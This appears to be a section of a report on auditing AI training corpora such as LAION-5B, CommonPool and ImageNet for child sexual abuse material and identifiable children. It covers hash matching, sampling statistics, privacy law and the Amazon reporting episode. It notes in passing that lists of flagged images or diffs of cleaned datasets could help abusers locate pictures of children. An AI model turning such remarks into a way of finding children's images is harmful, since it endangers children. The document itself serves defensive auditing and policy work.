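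The validated count is a lower bound on the CSAM the original dataset linked to. The team checked only the entries that seemed most suspicious, and PhotoDNA could recognise only images on its lists. About 30% of the links they checked no longer worked. If the dead links had contained the same share of CSAM as the live ones, the original total would have been about 43% higher (1 / 0.7). It was probably higher still, since Thiel expected abuse images to go offline faster than other pictures. His "gut feeling", which took in ambiguous and unseen material, was that the true total was two to five times what the audit had found.

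LAION had tried to filter out illegal content before releasing the dataset, using a machine-learning model to compare pictures with a list of unwanted terms. Some of these terms were legal concepts, which a model can't be expected to associate with anything visible. Thiel argued that LAION could have removed all the known material while building the dataset if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. LAION's staff were aware of the risk. In a public chat quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024), its lead engineer wrote that "there’s no guarantee all of them are out".

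### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the audit. LAION had just learned of the findings from Bloomberg, and later complained that researchers should have told it first so it could act sooner. It also took down LAION-400M, an earlier, smaller dataset.

LAION could not safely repair the dataset by deleting only the offending links. The sites that host such datasets record every change, so anyone could have compared the versions before and after the deletion and obtained a list of links to abuse images. Thiel concluded that the dataset would need much more extensive changes.

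LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had computed cryptographic hashes of the original images in early 2023 to protect the dataset from tampering, so it could compare those hashes with its partners' lists without opening a link or downloading a picture.

| Source of the list | Hashes on the list | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | about 2.2 million | 18 |
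| C3P | about 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All lists, counting each link once | about 16.2 million | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outsiders had validated for Stanford. At most 1,147 of the links matched the IWF and C3P lists, so at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only Thiel's much shorter list. Many of these were probably altered copies, which PhotoDNA can recognise but an exact hash cannot, or images that the classifier had found. A developer who used only the exact hashes from the IWF and C3P would have left those 1,089 links in the dataset.

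LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to material its partners knew of in July 2024. That is reasonable for the number of working links on its partners' lists, because many of the 2,236 had probably gone dead. But exact hashes would miss altered copies of known images and images that nobody had yet reported, so the figure doesn't refute estimates of many thousands, although LAION argues that it does.

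LAION also removed about 65 million other entries, 1.1% of the dataset, that its classifier had rated as very likely to be explicit and whose text contained terms that child-protection organisations had recommended screening for. This may have removed some unlisted abuse images. It also keeps the list of removed links from serving as a directory of abuse images, because anyone who compares the old and new versions gets tens of millions of links, nearly all to other material. People who still hold the old dataset can use the same comparison to clean their copies.

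### NudeNet and PixelProse

A dataset for building safety filters can itself contain CSAM. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (2025), C3P reported examining NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. Using image matching and manual review, C3P found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims.

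That is about one image in 1,000, a far higher share than the audit found in LAION-5B. Much of the difference is expected because NudeNet's creators deliberately collected sexual images, partly from pornography sites. C3P's count also covers a broader category than CSAM, and its analysts could look at the pictures. But like the hash searches of LAION-5B, the review looked only for abuse images that C3P already knew about.

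The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. C3P sent a removal notice to the site that distributed it, and the site no longer offers the images. Copies may well remain elsewhere. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. In a sample of 50 of these projects, 13 used the images and 29 relied on the classifier or model. C3P recommends that ethics boards ask researchers where their data comes from before approving a project.

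A match is hard to interpret without an authorised reviewer, as the PixelProse dataset shows. Singla and colleagues built it from three existing collections, and it has more than 16 million images with detailed captions. They used PhotoDNA to check the 6.2 million or so images from CommonPool and removed all 92 that matched. They thought most of the matches were probably false positives, because Google's Gemini service, which blocks images that raise child-safety concerns, had not flagged them.

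The absence of a flag from Gemini is weak evidence, since nobody has published its detection rate for this material. The number of matches gives some support to Singla and colleagues' view. At the rate of suspected items in the LAION-5B audit, 6.2 million images would contain three or four, not 92. But the Stanford team checked only part of LAION-5B, and the collections differ. Singla and colleagues do not describe any review of the matches by an organisation like C3P, so anywhere from zero to 92 of them could be child sexual abuse imagery. Removing them all was still sensible, because the dataset lost almost nothing.

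### Amazon's million reports

In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of publicly available images and videos before training its AI models. It reported 1,098,047 of them to NCMEC as suspected CSAM and removed them all from its training data.

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which a company might tick for a generated image, a user's request or, as Amazon did, an old photograph found in training data. Many people at first mistook the reports for evidence of a wave of AI-generated abuse images.

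In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), a Bloomberg story from January, an Amazon spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material and that a tool had compared the data with hashes of known CSAM. The spokesperson said Amazon had deliberately set "an over-inclusive threshold", which produced "a high percentage of false positives". The hashes were almost certainly perceptual, since a cryptographic hash has no threshold to loosen.

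Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, told Bloomberg that the reports were "inactionable". They contained almost nothing about where the material came from or whether it was still online, so NCMEC could not get it removed or help the police find offenders. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the file or its hash. NCMEC therefore could not check the matches, and it learned about the false positives only in January 2026.

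After Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry, Amazon (2026) told him in a letter that April that human reviewers had since confirmed only 4,376 of the items as CSAM. The other 1,093,671, or 99.60%, were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

The precision was only 0.4% mainly because CSAM was so rare in the data, not because the tool often mistook innocent pictures for it. Amazon says in its transparency report only that it scanned "billions" of items. If it scanned at least two billion, the tool wrongly flagged at most about one in 1,800 items.

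A developer can delete a million wrongly flagged pictures from a corpus of billions with little loss, so a loose threshold makes sense for removal. It makes less sense for reporting, because each report can take up an investigator's time. At ten seconds each, reviewing all 1.1 million items would take about 3,050 hours, and reviewers would spend some of that time looking at real abuse. Amazon reported the matches before it paid for the review.

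Amazon's account of its data also changed. In January, the spokesperson said the company lacked the information needed for an actionable report. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarised NCMEC's letter to Grassley, which quotes an Amazon representative as saying that the company's systems "were intentionally designed not to collect or retain" details of the content. But by April, Amazon had reviewed the flagged items and sent NCMEC the addresses of confirmed CSAM where available, so it could evidently recover much of the missing information.

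By August, Amazon had started having people review matches from the public web before reporting them. Its reports now include source addresses, file names and the files themselves, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

Other developers have said much less about their screening. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan training data and have reported suspected CSAM to NCMEC. Meta and Anthropic also scan theirs, but Anthropic said it had not reported any such material from its training data, and Meta did not say whether it had found any. McNulty said that companies other than Amazon had together made only "a handful of reports". This is hard to reconcile with NCMEC's later figures for 2025, which list more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data separately from Amazon's 1.1 million.

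### The law in the United States

American law requires electronic service providers, such as social networks and cloud companies, to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC, but not to search for it. The law also did not require Amazon to say where the material it reported came from, so the company could file a million unusable reports without breaking the reporting rules.

The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the reporting duty to cover the online enticement of children, as Ossoff (2026) notes in a letter to NCMEC. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, told Grassley that it keeps data on reported users for 12 months to comply with the act. These rules fit a platform with users better than a scraped corpus, where the developer may know nothing about the person who posted an image.

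Outside auditors face greater legal risk. Thiel said people who had suspected a problem in LAION-5B were not legally allowed to look for abuse images, and would have had to report any they found. He thought this helped explain why nobody had quantified the problem earlier. Stanford's approach reduced the risk because PhotoDNA fetched the images it checked and C3P did the viewing. An auditor without such partners could not easily repeat the work.

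The law is also unclear about people who downloaded LAION-5B's images before the audit. They probably held some CSAM without knowing it. Thiel observed that the laws were mostly written with deliberate possession in mind, and that nobody was sure how they apply to a thousand illegal pictures among almost six billion.

### The law in the United Kingdom

Creating, possessing or distributing CSAM is illegal in the UK even if AI generated it. Anyone who tests whether an image model can produce CSAM therefore risks creating an illegal image. A speaker in a House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), warned that testers could face prosecution.

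In November 2025, the UK government proposed a "technology testing defence" that would cover tests of AI models for CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The defence became part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. It protects only organisations that a minister authorises through regulations, so nobody is protected until those regulations are in force. Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, according to a memorandum from UK Parliament.

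Its stated purpose is model testing, so it may not cover someone who wants to inspect suspicious images in a training corpus. Hash matching through an authorised organisation remains safer.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. There are defences for preventing or investigating crime and for work by the intelligence agencies or Ofcom, the communications regulator. The government says the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The offence did not take effect when the act became law, and in August 2026 the official text still marked it as not in force.

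Britain is also starting to require more than hash matching, though so far only from online platforms. Rules that Ofcom finalised in November 2026 would require large platforms to use tools that can detect previously unseen CSAM in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

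## Auditing a corpus for identifiable children

Ordinary pictures of children are legal to look at, so an auditor needs only access to the corpus to search for them, not a hash list or an authorised partner. These audits have mostly looked for identifiable children, meaning those a stranger could trace, for example from a photo of a child's face with a caption that gives a name or school. Such children are easy to find in large web datasets, but estimating their number is harder and depends mainly on how the auditor chose which images to look at.

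### Human Rights Watch and LAION-5B

In 2024 Hye Jung Han, a researcher at the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, reported on her review of small parts of LAION-5B. An early account, Just Security's *Children's Personal Photos Are Powering AI Exploitation*, reports 41 personal photos of children among 600 images. In June, Human Rights Watch announced that it had found 170 photos of children from at least ten Brazilian states. In July, the group's *Australia* reported 190 photos of children from every Australian state and territory.

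Some children's names were in the image's caption, and others were in its web address. One Brazilian photo shows a two-year-old touching the fingers of her newborn sister. Its caption and the data embedded in the file contain both girls' names and the name and exact location of the hospital. An Australian caption gives the full names of two boys, aged three and four, and the name of their preschool in Perth. Families had posted some of the photos on personal blogs and photo-sharing sites, while schools and hired photographers had uploaded others. Many of the photos did not turn up when Human Rights Watch searched for them online.

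One image came from an "unlisted" YouTube video, which doesn't appear in search results but can be watched by anyone with the link. It shows two boys pulling faces during Schoolies, the week when Australian school leavers celebrate the end of their exams. School leavers can be 18, so even a careful reviewer might misjudge whether the boys are minors. Human Rights Watch treated the video as private and pointed out that YouTube's terms mostly forbid scraping people's faces. LAION answered, in Information Age's *Photos of Australian kids used to train AI without consent*, that everything Human Rights Watch had found was publicly available. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a crawler can collect an image from any address it finds, even if the owner meant to share that address with only a few friends.

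In September, Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* gave higher figures of 358 Brazilian and 362 Australian children. The earlier figures counted photos, so Han had not necessarily found any more pictures. LAION recorded on 30 May that she had sent it 399 links, 41 from a first report and 358 from a second. The 358 links are close to the 360 photos in the June and July announcements. Those photos would show 720 children if they averaged two children each, which is plausible for pictures of siblings and classmates. In that case, the match between the 358 links and the 358 Brazilian children is a coincidence.

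LAION confirmed that its dataset contained the photos Human Rights Watch had reported. It inspected the 399 links and concluded that only some led to private information about children, but it removed every matching link. Human Rights Watch checked that the photos were missing from Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version of the dataset.

LAION also said that families were responsible for protecting the photos. It told Information Age that parents "should behave responsibly" and keep sensitive material about their children off the public internet, and it urged Human Rights Watch to ask families to take the pictures down. It argued that other collectors will keep copying a photo as long as it stays online, mostly into datasets that outsiders can't inspect.

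That is true, but parents may not know that a school or a photographer has put a picture online. Deleting the original can also leave copies behind. Hong and colleagues traced an image in CommonPool, a military document showing an American's social security number, to a social media account in that person's name. The image was also on a separate image-hosting site, where it would have stayed if the account's owner had deleted the original.

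### What a random sample can show

LAION objected to drawing conclusions from the review, telling ABC News (2024) that the amount of data was too "tiny" and Information Age that the samples were "handpicked". Only the objection about handpicking is serious.

Suppose an auditor draws *n* images at random, so that every image in the corpus has the same chance of selection, and *k* of them show a child. The estimated prevalence is *p* = *k* / *n*, and the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly:

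1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This formula does not include the size of the corpus. If 350 of 5,000 random images show a child, the estimated prevalence is 7.0%, plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, whether the corpus has five million images or five billion.

A sample of that size is much less informative about rare targets. If the true prevalence is *p*, the chance of finding no targets at all in *n* random images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest prevalence that is still compatible with an empty result:

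*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

For 5,000 images this is 0.06%, which sounds negligible but comes to about 3.5 million images in a dataset the size of LAION-5B.

| Random images checked without a hit | Highest compatible prevalence | Images in a corpus of 5.85 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 3.5 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 175,000 |
| 12.8 million | 0.000023% | 1,400 |

None of this works if the auditor searched for children, because *k* / *n* then measures how well the search worked. Human Rights Watch's announcements do not describe how Han selected the images, and the other accounts conflict. According to Ars Technica's *AI trains on kids’ photos even when parents use strict privacy settings* (2024), she called them a random sample of about 5,000 photos. ABC News reported that the images covered subjects from potatoes to planets.

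The size of the sample is uncertain. ABC News and Information Age give it as 5,850 images, but Human Rights Watch said only that it had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset. Since 0.0001% of 5.85 billion is exactly 5,850, the journalists may have calculated the number from that statement, in which case the actual sample was smaller.

If the 5,850 images were a random sample, 190 hits would mean that 3.2% of LAION-5B, or 190 million images, were identifiable photos of Australian children. That seems implausible, since Australia has only about 27 million people.

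Other measurements also make it very hard to believe that 3.2% of the images show children from Australia alone. Hong and colleagues ran two face detectors on 100,000 random images from CommonPool, which overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, and found faces in 19% and 25% of them. In LAION-Face, a collection of images with detected faces, about 12% showed a child. Multiplying these figures suggests that 2% to 3% of all the images show the face of a child from anywhere in the world. This is a rough calculation from two different datasets, but even its upper estimate is below 3.2%.

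Han told ABC News that children seemed over-represented in the images she had looked at, which she called "quite strange". Her way of selecting images most likely favoured children, or Australia, or both. An auditor who searches by keyword, or who looks for more images from a site that has already yielded an image of a child, will get a sample skewed in this way. The reviews therefore prove that the dataset contains identifiable children and show how easily a stranger could trace some of them, but they cannot show what share of the dataset these children make up. Human Rights Watch concluded that it had probably found only a small part of the total. That conclusion does not depend on random selection, because the organisation had looked at fewer than one image in a million.

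### Infants in ImageNet

*Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020), an earlier audit, also found children without estimating how many there were. It examined a part of ImageNet that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers, with about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, most of them kinds of object or animal. Prabhu and Birhane ran existing face-analysis models over the images to count the people in each class and estimate their ages. They used the results to pick out smaller groups of images, then labelled these by hand and found infants in 30 classes.

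A class with one baby adds as much to this total as a class with hundreds, so the total cannot be converted into a share of the images. The total also depends on which groups the models selected for labelling, and the models were not very reliable. One detected about 101,000 people in the dataset, while another detected about 132,000 even though it covered only the training images. Prabhu and Birhane attribute some of the difference to the second model's higher false positive rate.

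### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues' audit comes much closer to measuring prevalence because it used a random subset of CommonPool. The subset has 12.8 million entries, a thousandth of the total, so each item found in it represents about a thousand in the full collection. When the team downloaded it in April 2025, 21.4% of the image links no longer worked.

Hong and colleagues could not look at millions of pictures, so they started by searching the captions for words such as "child" and checking the matches by eye. They found images of children's birth certificates and passports. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption. Many of these images came from news articles and blogs. Hong and colleagues think the parents may well have agreed to publication there, though not to any other use. A keyword search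 finds only what people wrote in captions, so these examples don't show how many such images the dataset contains.

The audit also included a search for entries from websites aimed at children. Cloudflare, a commercial service, labels some sites as safe for kids, and about 12,700 entries came from those sites. The label was a poor guide to children's personal information, since the images were mostly of toys and cartoons. A third of the entries came from a forum for radio-control enthusiasts.

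Hong and colleagues then looked for entries from 52 sites in certification programmes under COPPA, the American rule that protects the personal information of children under 13. They found 315 and examined all of them. Fourteen showed a child's face, 20 showed an adult's, and 14 contained a name. They estimate from the 315 entries that the whole of CommonPool has between 272,000 and 358,000 entries from these sites, but most of the entries show no child. Scaling up the 14 entries with a child's face in the same way gives about 14,000 images, with a plausible range of roughly 8,000 to 23,000.

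The most useful figure on children comes from a test of CommonPool's privacy protection. The dataset's download program blurs every face that a detector called SCRFD found, unless the user turns this off. To see what SCRFD had missed, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images. It found at least one face in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. The researchers checked these by eye and found real human faces in 854, drawings in 357, and no face in 234. Of the 854, 48 unambiguously showed the face of a child under 13.

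Because the 100,000 images were a random sample, a rate of 48 in 100,000 implies about 6.1 million such images in CommonPool, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 8.1 million. The total number of images of children must be much higher, since the count leaves out teenagers, children of uncertain age, faces that both detectors missed and all the faces that SCRFD did find. But the number of identifiable children among the 6.1 million could be much lower. Most of the unblurred faces covered less than 400 square pixels (20 by 20), and Hong and colleagues do not report how many of the 48 images also came with a name.

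They also found that location data like that in the Brazilian hospital photo is fairly common. Cameras and phones can store the time, the place and the owner's name in an image file's Exif tags. About 102,000 images in the subset had a location tag. In a sample of 5,000 of these, 28.6% contained precise coordinates, and about 6% of those also had a full name. This suggests around 29 million images with precise coordinates in the whole collection, though most presumably do not show children.

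### Correcting a detector's count

An auditor can also run a child detector over the entire corpus and correct the flagged share *q* for the detector's errors. With a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*, the prevalence is:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The correction works only if *d* and *f* are right for the corpus in question. For the detector that Creţu and colleagues ran on CC3M, the formula gives:

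*p* = (0.272 − 0.350) / (0.939 − 0.350) = −0.13

A prevalence of minus 13% is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong for CC3M as a whole. If the false positive rate of 35.0% applied to the whole dataset, the detector would have flagged more images than it did, even if none of them showed a child. That rate comes from the benchmark by Kireev and colleagues, which leaves out every image in which a program found no people.

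Kireev and colleagues' labels can be used to estimate how often the detector flagged images without people. About 7% of CC3M images showed a child, 35% showed people but no child, and 58% showed nobody. At the measured rates, the detector would have flagged images from the first two groups equal to 6.6% and 12.2% of the dataset. The other flagged images, 8.4% of the dataset, must have shown nobody, so the detector flagged about 14% of the images without people. This estimate assumes that the program discarded no images of children.

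An auditor can at least see that a negative prevalence is wrong. If the measured false positive rate had been 25% instead of 35%, the formula would have given a prevalence of about 3%, which looks reasonable but is less than half the figure from the hand labels.

It is safer not to borrow error rates from another set of images at all. The auditor can run the detector, draw one random sample from the images it flagged and another from the rest, and label both by hand. If *a* is the share of flagged images that show a child and *b* is the share among the others, then:

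*p* = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

On CC3M, the hand labels and the detection rate imply values of about 24% for *a* and 0.6% for *b*. The formula then gives 0.272 × 24% + 0.728 × 0.6%, or about 7%. Sampling the unflagged images matters most when targets are rare, because a small error in *b* applies to most of the corpus.

The same approach would show whether the 7% figure is too low. Kireev and colleagues discarded images without people, because sampling directly would have meant labelling far more images to find the same number of children, but they labelled none of the discarded images. If 1% of those showed a child, perhaps as a small figure in the background, the true prevalence would be about 7.7%.

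### Corpora that outsiders cannot see

All of these audits depended on open datasets. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it could do its research only because LAION had published its links, and that nobody outside AI companies examines their private datasets. LAION makes the same point in its defence. Hong and colleagues worry that audits like theirs could make developers even more secretive, for fear of legal trouble. Developers do have a reason to be secretive, since LAION's openness led to public criticism that a company with the same photos in a private corpus would have avoided.

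Prabhu and Birhane gave the example of JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset of more than 300 million images. In 2020, outsiders did not know what the letters stood for. The closest dataset Prabhu and Birhane could examine was Open Images, which they describe as an open variant of JFT-300M. There they found photos of children taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and confirmed with an uploader that there had been no consent. They took this as a hint that JFT-300M had similar problems, though the open collection may not be typical of the private one.

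The makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen have all said they trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of image links. An outsider who has the original list still may not know which images a developer filtered out, which links were dead by the time of download, or what private or licensed material the developer added.

Examining a finished model cannot reveal what share of its training corpus shows children. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have used training captions to get Stable Diffusion and Imagen to generate near-copies of training images. A near-copy is strong evidence that a particular photo was in the training data, but failing to produce one proves little, because models do not reproduce most of their training images.

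A developer could publish the share of images that show children without releasing the corpus. Prabhu and Birhane proposed that curators issue a "dataset audit card" with each dataset, stating its goals, how they assembled it and its known shortcomings. Their card for ImageNet includes the number of people detected, their average estimated ages and the 30 classes with infants. A card about children would be more useful if it reported results from a random sample. For example, if a developer drew 5,000 images from the final training corpus, and two reviewers found a child in 350 of them and a named child in 12, the estimated prevalence would be 6.3% to 7.7% for children and about 0.12% to 0.42% for named children. In a corpus of 5.85 billion images, the second range would mean 7 to 25 million images of named children.

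Readers would also need the definition of a child, the reviewers' rules for what makes one identifiable, and the date and version of the corpus. If the developer used a detector, the card should give its error rates on that corpus rather than on a public benchmark. Totals like these don't expose any individual child, but strangers could use a published list of the flagged images to find those images.

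Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer had drawn the sample fairly. The developer can reduce the need for trust by numbering every item in the corpus and publishing a cryptographic hash of the numbered list. An outside auditor then picks random numbers, and the developer shows the auditor those items under a confidentiality agreement. The developer cannot swap awkward images for harmless ones afterwards, because the list would no longer match its hash. The method cannot prove that the list was complete, so a developer who left part of the training data off it could still pass the audit.

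## What classification costs in privacy

A developer who wants to remove children's data from a corpus has to inspect everyone's data, whereas an auditor who draws a random sample needs to look at only a few thousand items. The search also produces a list of where the children's material is.

Most of the material inspected has nothing to do with children. On CC3M, Creţu and colleagues ran their filter over about 14 images for every one that showed a child.

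The list of flagged images is dangerous because it saves work for anyone looking for pictures of children. Caetano and colleagues warn that someone with very little programming skill could use their removal method to locate children's images in any collection. About one in four of the CC3M images that the filter flagged shows a child. A more accurate detector would wrongly remove fewer pictures of adults, but its list would also be more useful to an abuser.

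The list can leak even if the developer never publishes it. Anyone with copies of the dataset from before and after filtering can compare them to find what was removed. LAION had to consider this risk when it removed links to abuse images.

### Writers' ages and strangers' faces

Someone who writes under a pseudonym and never mentions their age may have left it out on purpose. Age inference overrides that choice, and careful editing does not reliably prevent it. Staab and colleagues found that language models could often infer age even after software had removed personal details. If a developer also asks the model for the evidence behind each label, the stored answers may reveal more than the age, such as the writer's school, illness or quarrels at home.

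Face analysis creates records about bystanders. Amazon's service returns estimated attributes for up to 100 faces per image, so one photo of a street festival can produce age estimates for 100 strangers. A vision model that answers a yes-or-no question about the whole picture produces one label for the image instead of a record for each person. LLaVA is less intrusive than Amazon's service in this respect, and it also found more of the children in the ICCWD benchmark.

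### Children's photos in test sets

Measuring how well a detector finds real children requires pictures of real children. Kireev and colleagues limited the intrusion by labelling apparent age without looking anyone up, so they did not need to learn any child's name or birthday. Caetano and colleagues used captions to identify teenagers, which probably made their labels more accurate but meant reading what families had written about their children, such as a parent's remark about a son's first day at school.

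Kireev and colleagues released the images' addresses instead of the images, so a parent can still prevent later downloads by taking a photo down. But each row of their table also lists the image's caption, label and number of people, along with a cryptographic and a perceptual hash that let users check they have the right picture. After a photo is taken down, its row still shows the label "Child" next to the old address, and anyone with a copy of the photo can use the hashes to confirm the match. The captions reveal little because CC3M leaves out names.

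The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the 1,675 child images to adapt an image generator. They consider the added risk marginal because other public datasets contain more pictures of children. They also accept that better detectors could help people build larger collections, but judge that the benefits outweigh this risk. The argument about marginal risk is reasonable for a single small dataset, but each new dataset makes it easier to justify the next one in the same way.

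Creţu and colleagues, a team that includes everyone who wrote the ICCWD paper, decided differently about their 2,000 labelled images from LAION-Face. They withheld the labels so that bad actors could not use them to test their own detectors. As a result, other researchers can't use those labels to check the published error rates.

In another experiment, the researchers used photos of three child celebrities from the children's public social media profiles. At the time, they took the public posts as a sign of consent. They later wondered whether they should have bought posed stock photos, and they write that ideally they would have asked the child and a parent. They kept the children's identities secret and labelled the resulting images themselves, because they thought it unethical to show outside annotators identifiable pictures of specific minors without consent.

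The detectors also depend on children's data. Caetano and colleagues acknowledge that the models they used were trained on images and captions of children, which conflicts with their aim of discouraging such training. They add that anyone who builds on their work gives developers another reason to keep using these models, so they present their method as a call to action and do not advocate its systematic use. They suggest research on detectors that can be trained without children's data, though it is hard to see how a model trained without pictures of children could recognise them reliably.

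### Outside services

Kireev and colleagues paid Amazon $12 to analyse their images and DeepSeek 12 cents to classify the captions. At these prices, a researcher has little financial reason to hesitate before sending thousands of strangers' pictures to another company. The pictures were already public, but the provider receives a selection in which nearly every image shows a person. Creţu and colleagues also sent captions from their LAION-Face sample to DeepSeek, and captions in that dataset can include real names. They didn't send the whole dataset, mainly because of the cost.

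A provider may also want to reuse the data it receives. Datenschutz-Notizen, a German data protection blog, describes a €950,000 fine that Spain's regulator imposed on a company that checks people's identity and age. Among other things, the company's settings allowed it to use customers' data for research and internal development unless they opted out, and the regulator did not accept this as consent. A stranger in a scraped photo has no such setting to change, so the developer has to rule out this reuse in its contract with the provider.

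### Is an estimated age biometric data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data as data that result from technical processing of a person's characteristics and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. An ordinary photograph does not meet this definition. Article 9 adds much stricter rules, which often require explicit consent, but only if the purpose of the processing is to identify someone.

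An age estimator is not meant to identify anyone, so Article 9 probably doesn't apply to it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gave a similar example in its guidelines on video cameras. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a shop may choose adverts by customers' apparent age and gender without processing biometric data, provided the system creates no templates to identify individuals. A template is a numerical description of a face that a program can compare with other pictures.

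It is less clear whether the estimator's internal data could identify someone. Marshalkin (2026) recounts in *Position* that Britain's regulator, the ICO, reviewed Yoti's age estimator in 2022. The ICO found that Article 9 did not apply but did not decide whether the system produced biometric data. Its 2024 guidance suggests that data may be biometric if they make identification possible, even if nobody intends to identify anyone and the data exist only briefly.

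Marshalkin, an engineer at Sumsub, which makes an age estimator, tested whether the vectors that 14 models compute from photos can show that two photos are of the same person. Half of the models were age estimators. Marshalkin set the threshold so that 1% of pairs showing different people wrongly matched. On the easiest set of photos, a face-recognition model missed 0.23% of the true matches, while the age estimators missed between 27% and 95%. A US federal identity standard allows only 0.01% false matches, and at that rate every age estimator missed at least 63% of the true matches.

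Marshalkin concludes that age estimators cannot identify individuals, but the figures support only a weaker claim. At a 1% false match rate, a model with no information about identity would miss about 99% of the true matches. The best age estimator, Sumsub's own, missed only 27%. It would still be useless for finding one person among a billion images, because it would return about ten million false matches. Among 30 photos of a school class, however, it would return fewer than one on average. The ICO's definition excludes outside knowledge of who might be in a small group, so accuracy within such groups may not matter legally, but it matters for privacy if the vectors leak.

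Sumsub's model got much better at matching photos of the same person when Marshalkin added a component trained on photos labelled by identity. It then missed 2% of the true matches on the easiest photos, but still missed 67% when the photos of a person were decades apart. Marshalkin argues that the addition creates a new face-recognition system, and that by the same logic every photograph would be biometric data. This is a good argument for a developer who keeps only the estimated age, but it is less convincing for one who stores the vectors, for example to search a corpus for similar pictures.

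The result may not carry over to detectors like LLaVA, which use a general-purpose image encoder. Marshalkin did not test LLaVA's encoder but did test another general-purpose one, Perception Encoder, which missed only 21% of the true matches, fewer than any of the age estimators.

Storing templates changes the legal position. The company fined in Spain argued that its tool only estimated age. The regulator looked at the whole service, which stored a template of each user's face to recognise them later, and applied Article 9. A corpus filter doesn't need to store templates. As of May 2026, Marshalkin knew of no enforcement action over an estimator's temporary internal data.

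Even if Article 9 doesn't apply, photos of recognisable people are still personal data, and scanning them can be unlawful for other reasons. In July 2025 France's regulator, CNIL, ruled against cameras that estimated the age of every customer in tobacco shops. According to Marshalkin, the cameras processed the images on site and stored nothing. CNIL still found them neither necessary nor proportionate, without settling whether the data were biometric. Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm, notes that customers had no real way to object. People in scraped photos usually can't object either, because they don't know about the scan. The cameras were also meant to protect children, so a developer can't assume that a good purpose makes scanning lawful.

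The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, and Marshalkin notes that the act's definition doesn't require identification. A face-based age estimator could therefore fall under the act's rules on sorting people by biometric data even if the GDPR does not treat its output as biometric. Sorting people by their social media activity does not count as biometric, so inferring a writer's age from posts probably doesn't either. An Illinois law covers scans of face geometry whatever their purpose, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. A developer who measures faces probably takes on more legal risk there than one who asks a general model about the whole picture.

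### Data a service holds and data it scrapes

Most law on children's data is written for companies that have a relationship with the child, for example through an account. Companies that scrape data usually have no such relationship.

| | Data a service holds about its users | Data scraped from the web |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of age | Stated birth date, account history | Usually only the page or picture |
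| Asking a parent | Possible through the account | Rarely possible |
| Correcting a wrong age label | The user can prove their age | The person is unlikely to know about it |

The GDPR sets a minimum age at which children can consent to an online service's use of their data, as the EDPB (2025) notes in a statement on age checks. The default is 16, and countries can lower it to 13. Scrapers rarely ask for consent and usually rely on "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. The regulation gives particular weight to those people's interests when they are children. A developer therefore has to take special care with children's data but often has to estimate ages to identify it.

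Checking ages can itself be too intrusive. According to Taylor Wessing, the EDPB advises against checking age with biometric data that identify people, especially where children are involved, and says platforms can often check age without identifying the user.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) rule requires certain online services to get parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It covers services aimed at children and services whose operators actually know they are collecting such information (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rule, amended it in 2025, and most of the new duties took effect on 22 April 2026 (Keller and Heckman, 2025).

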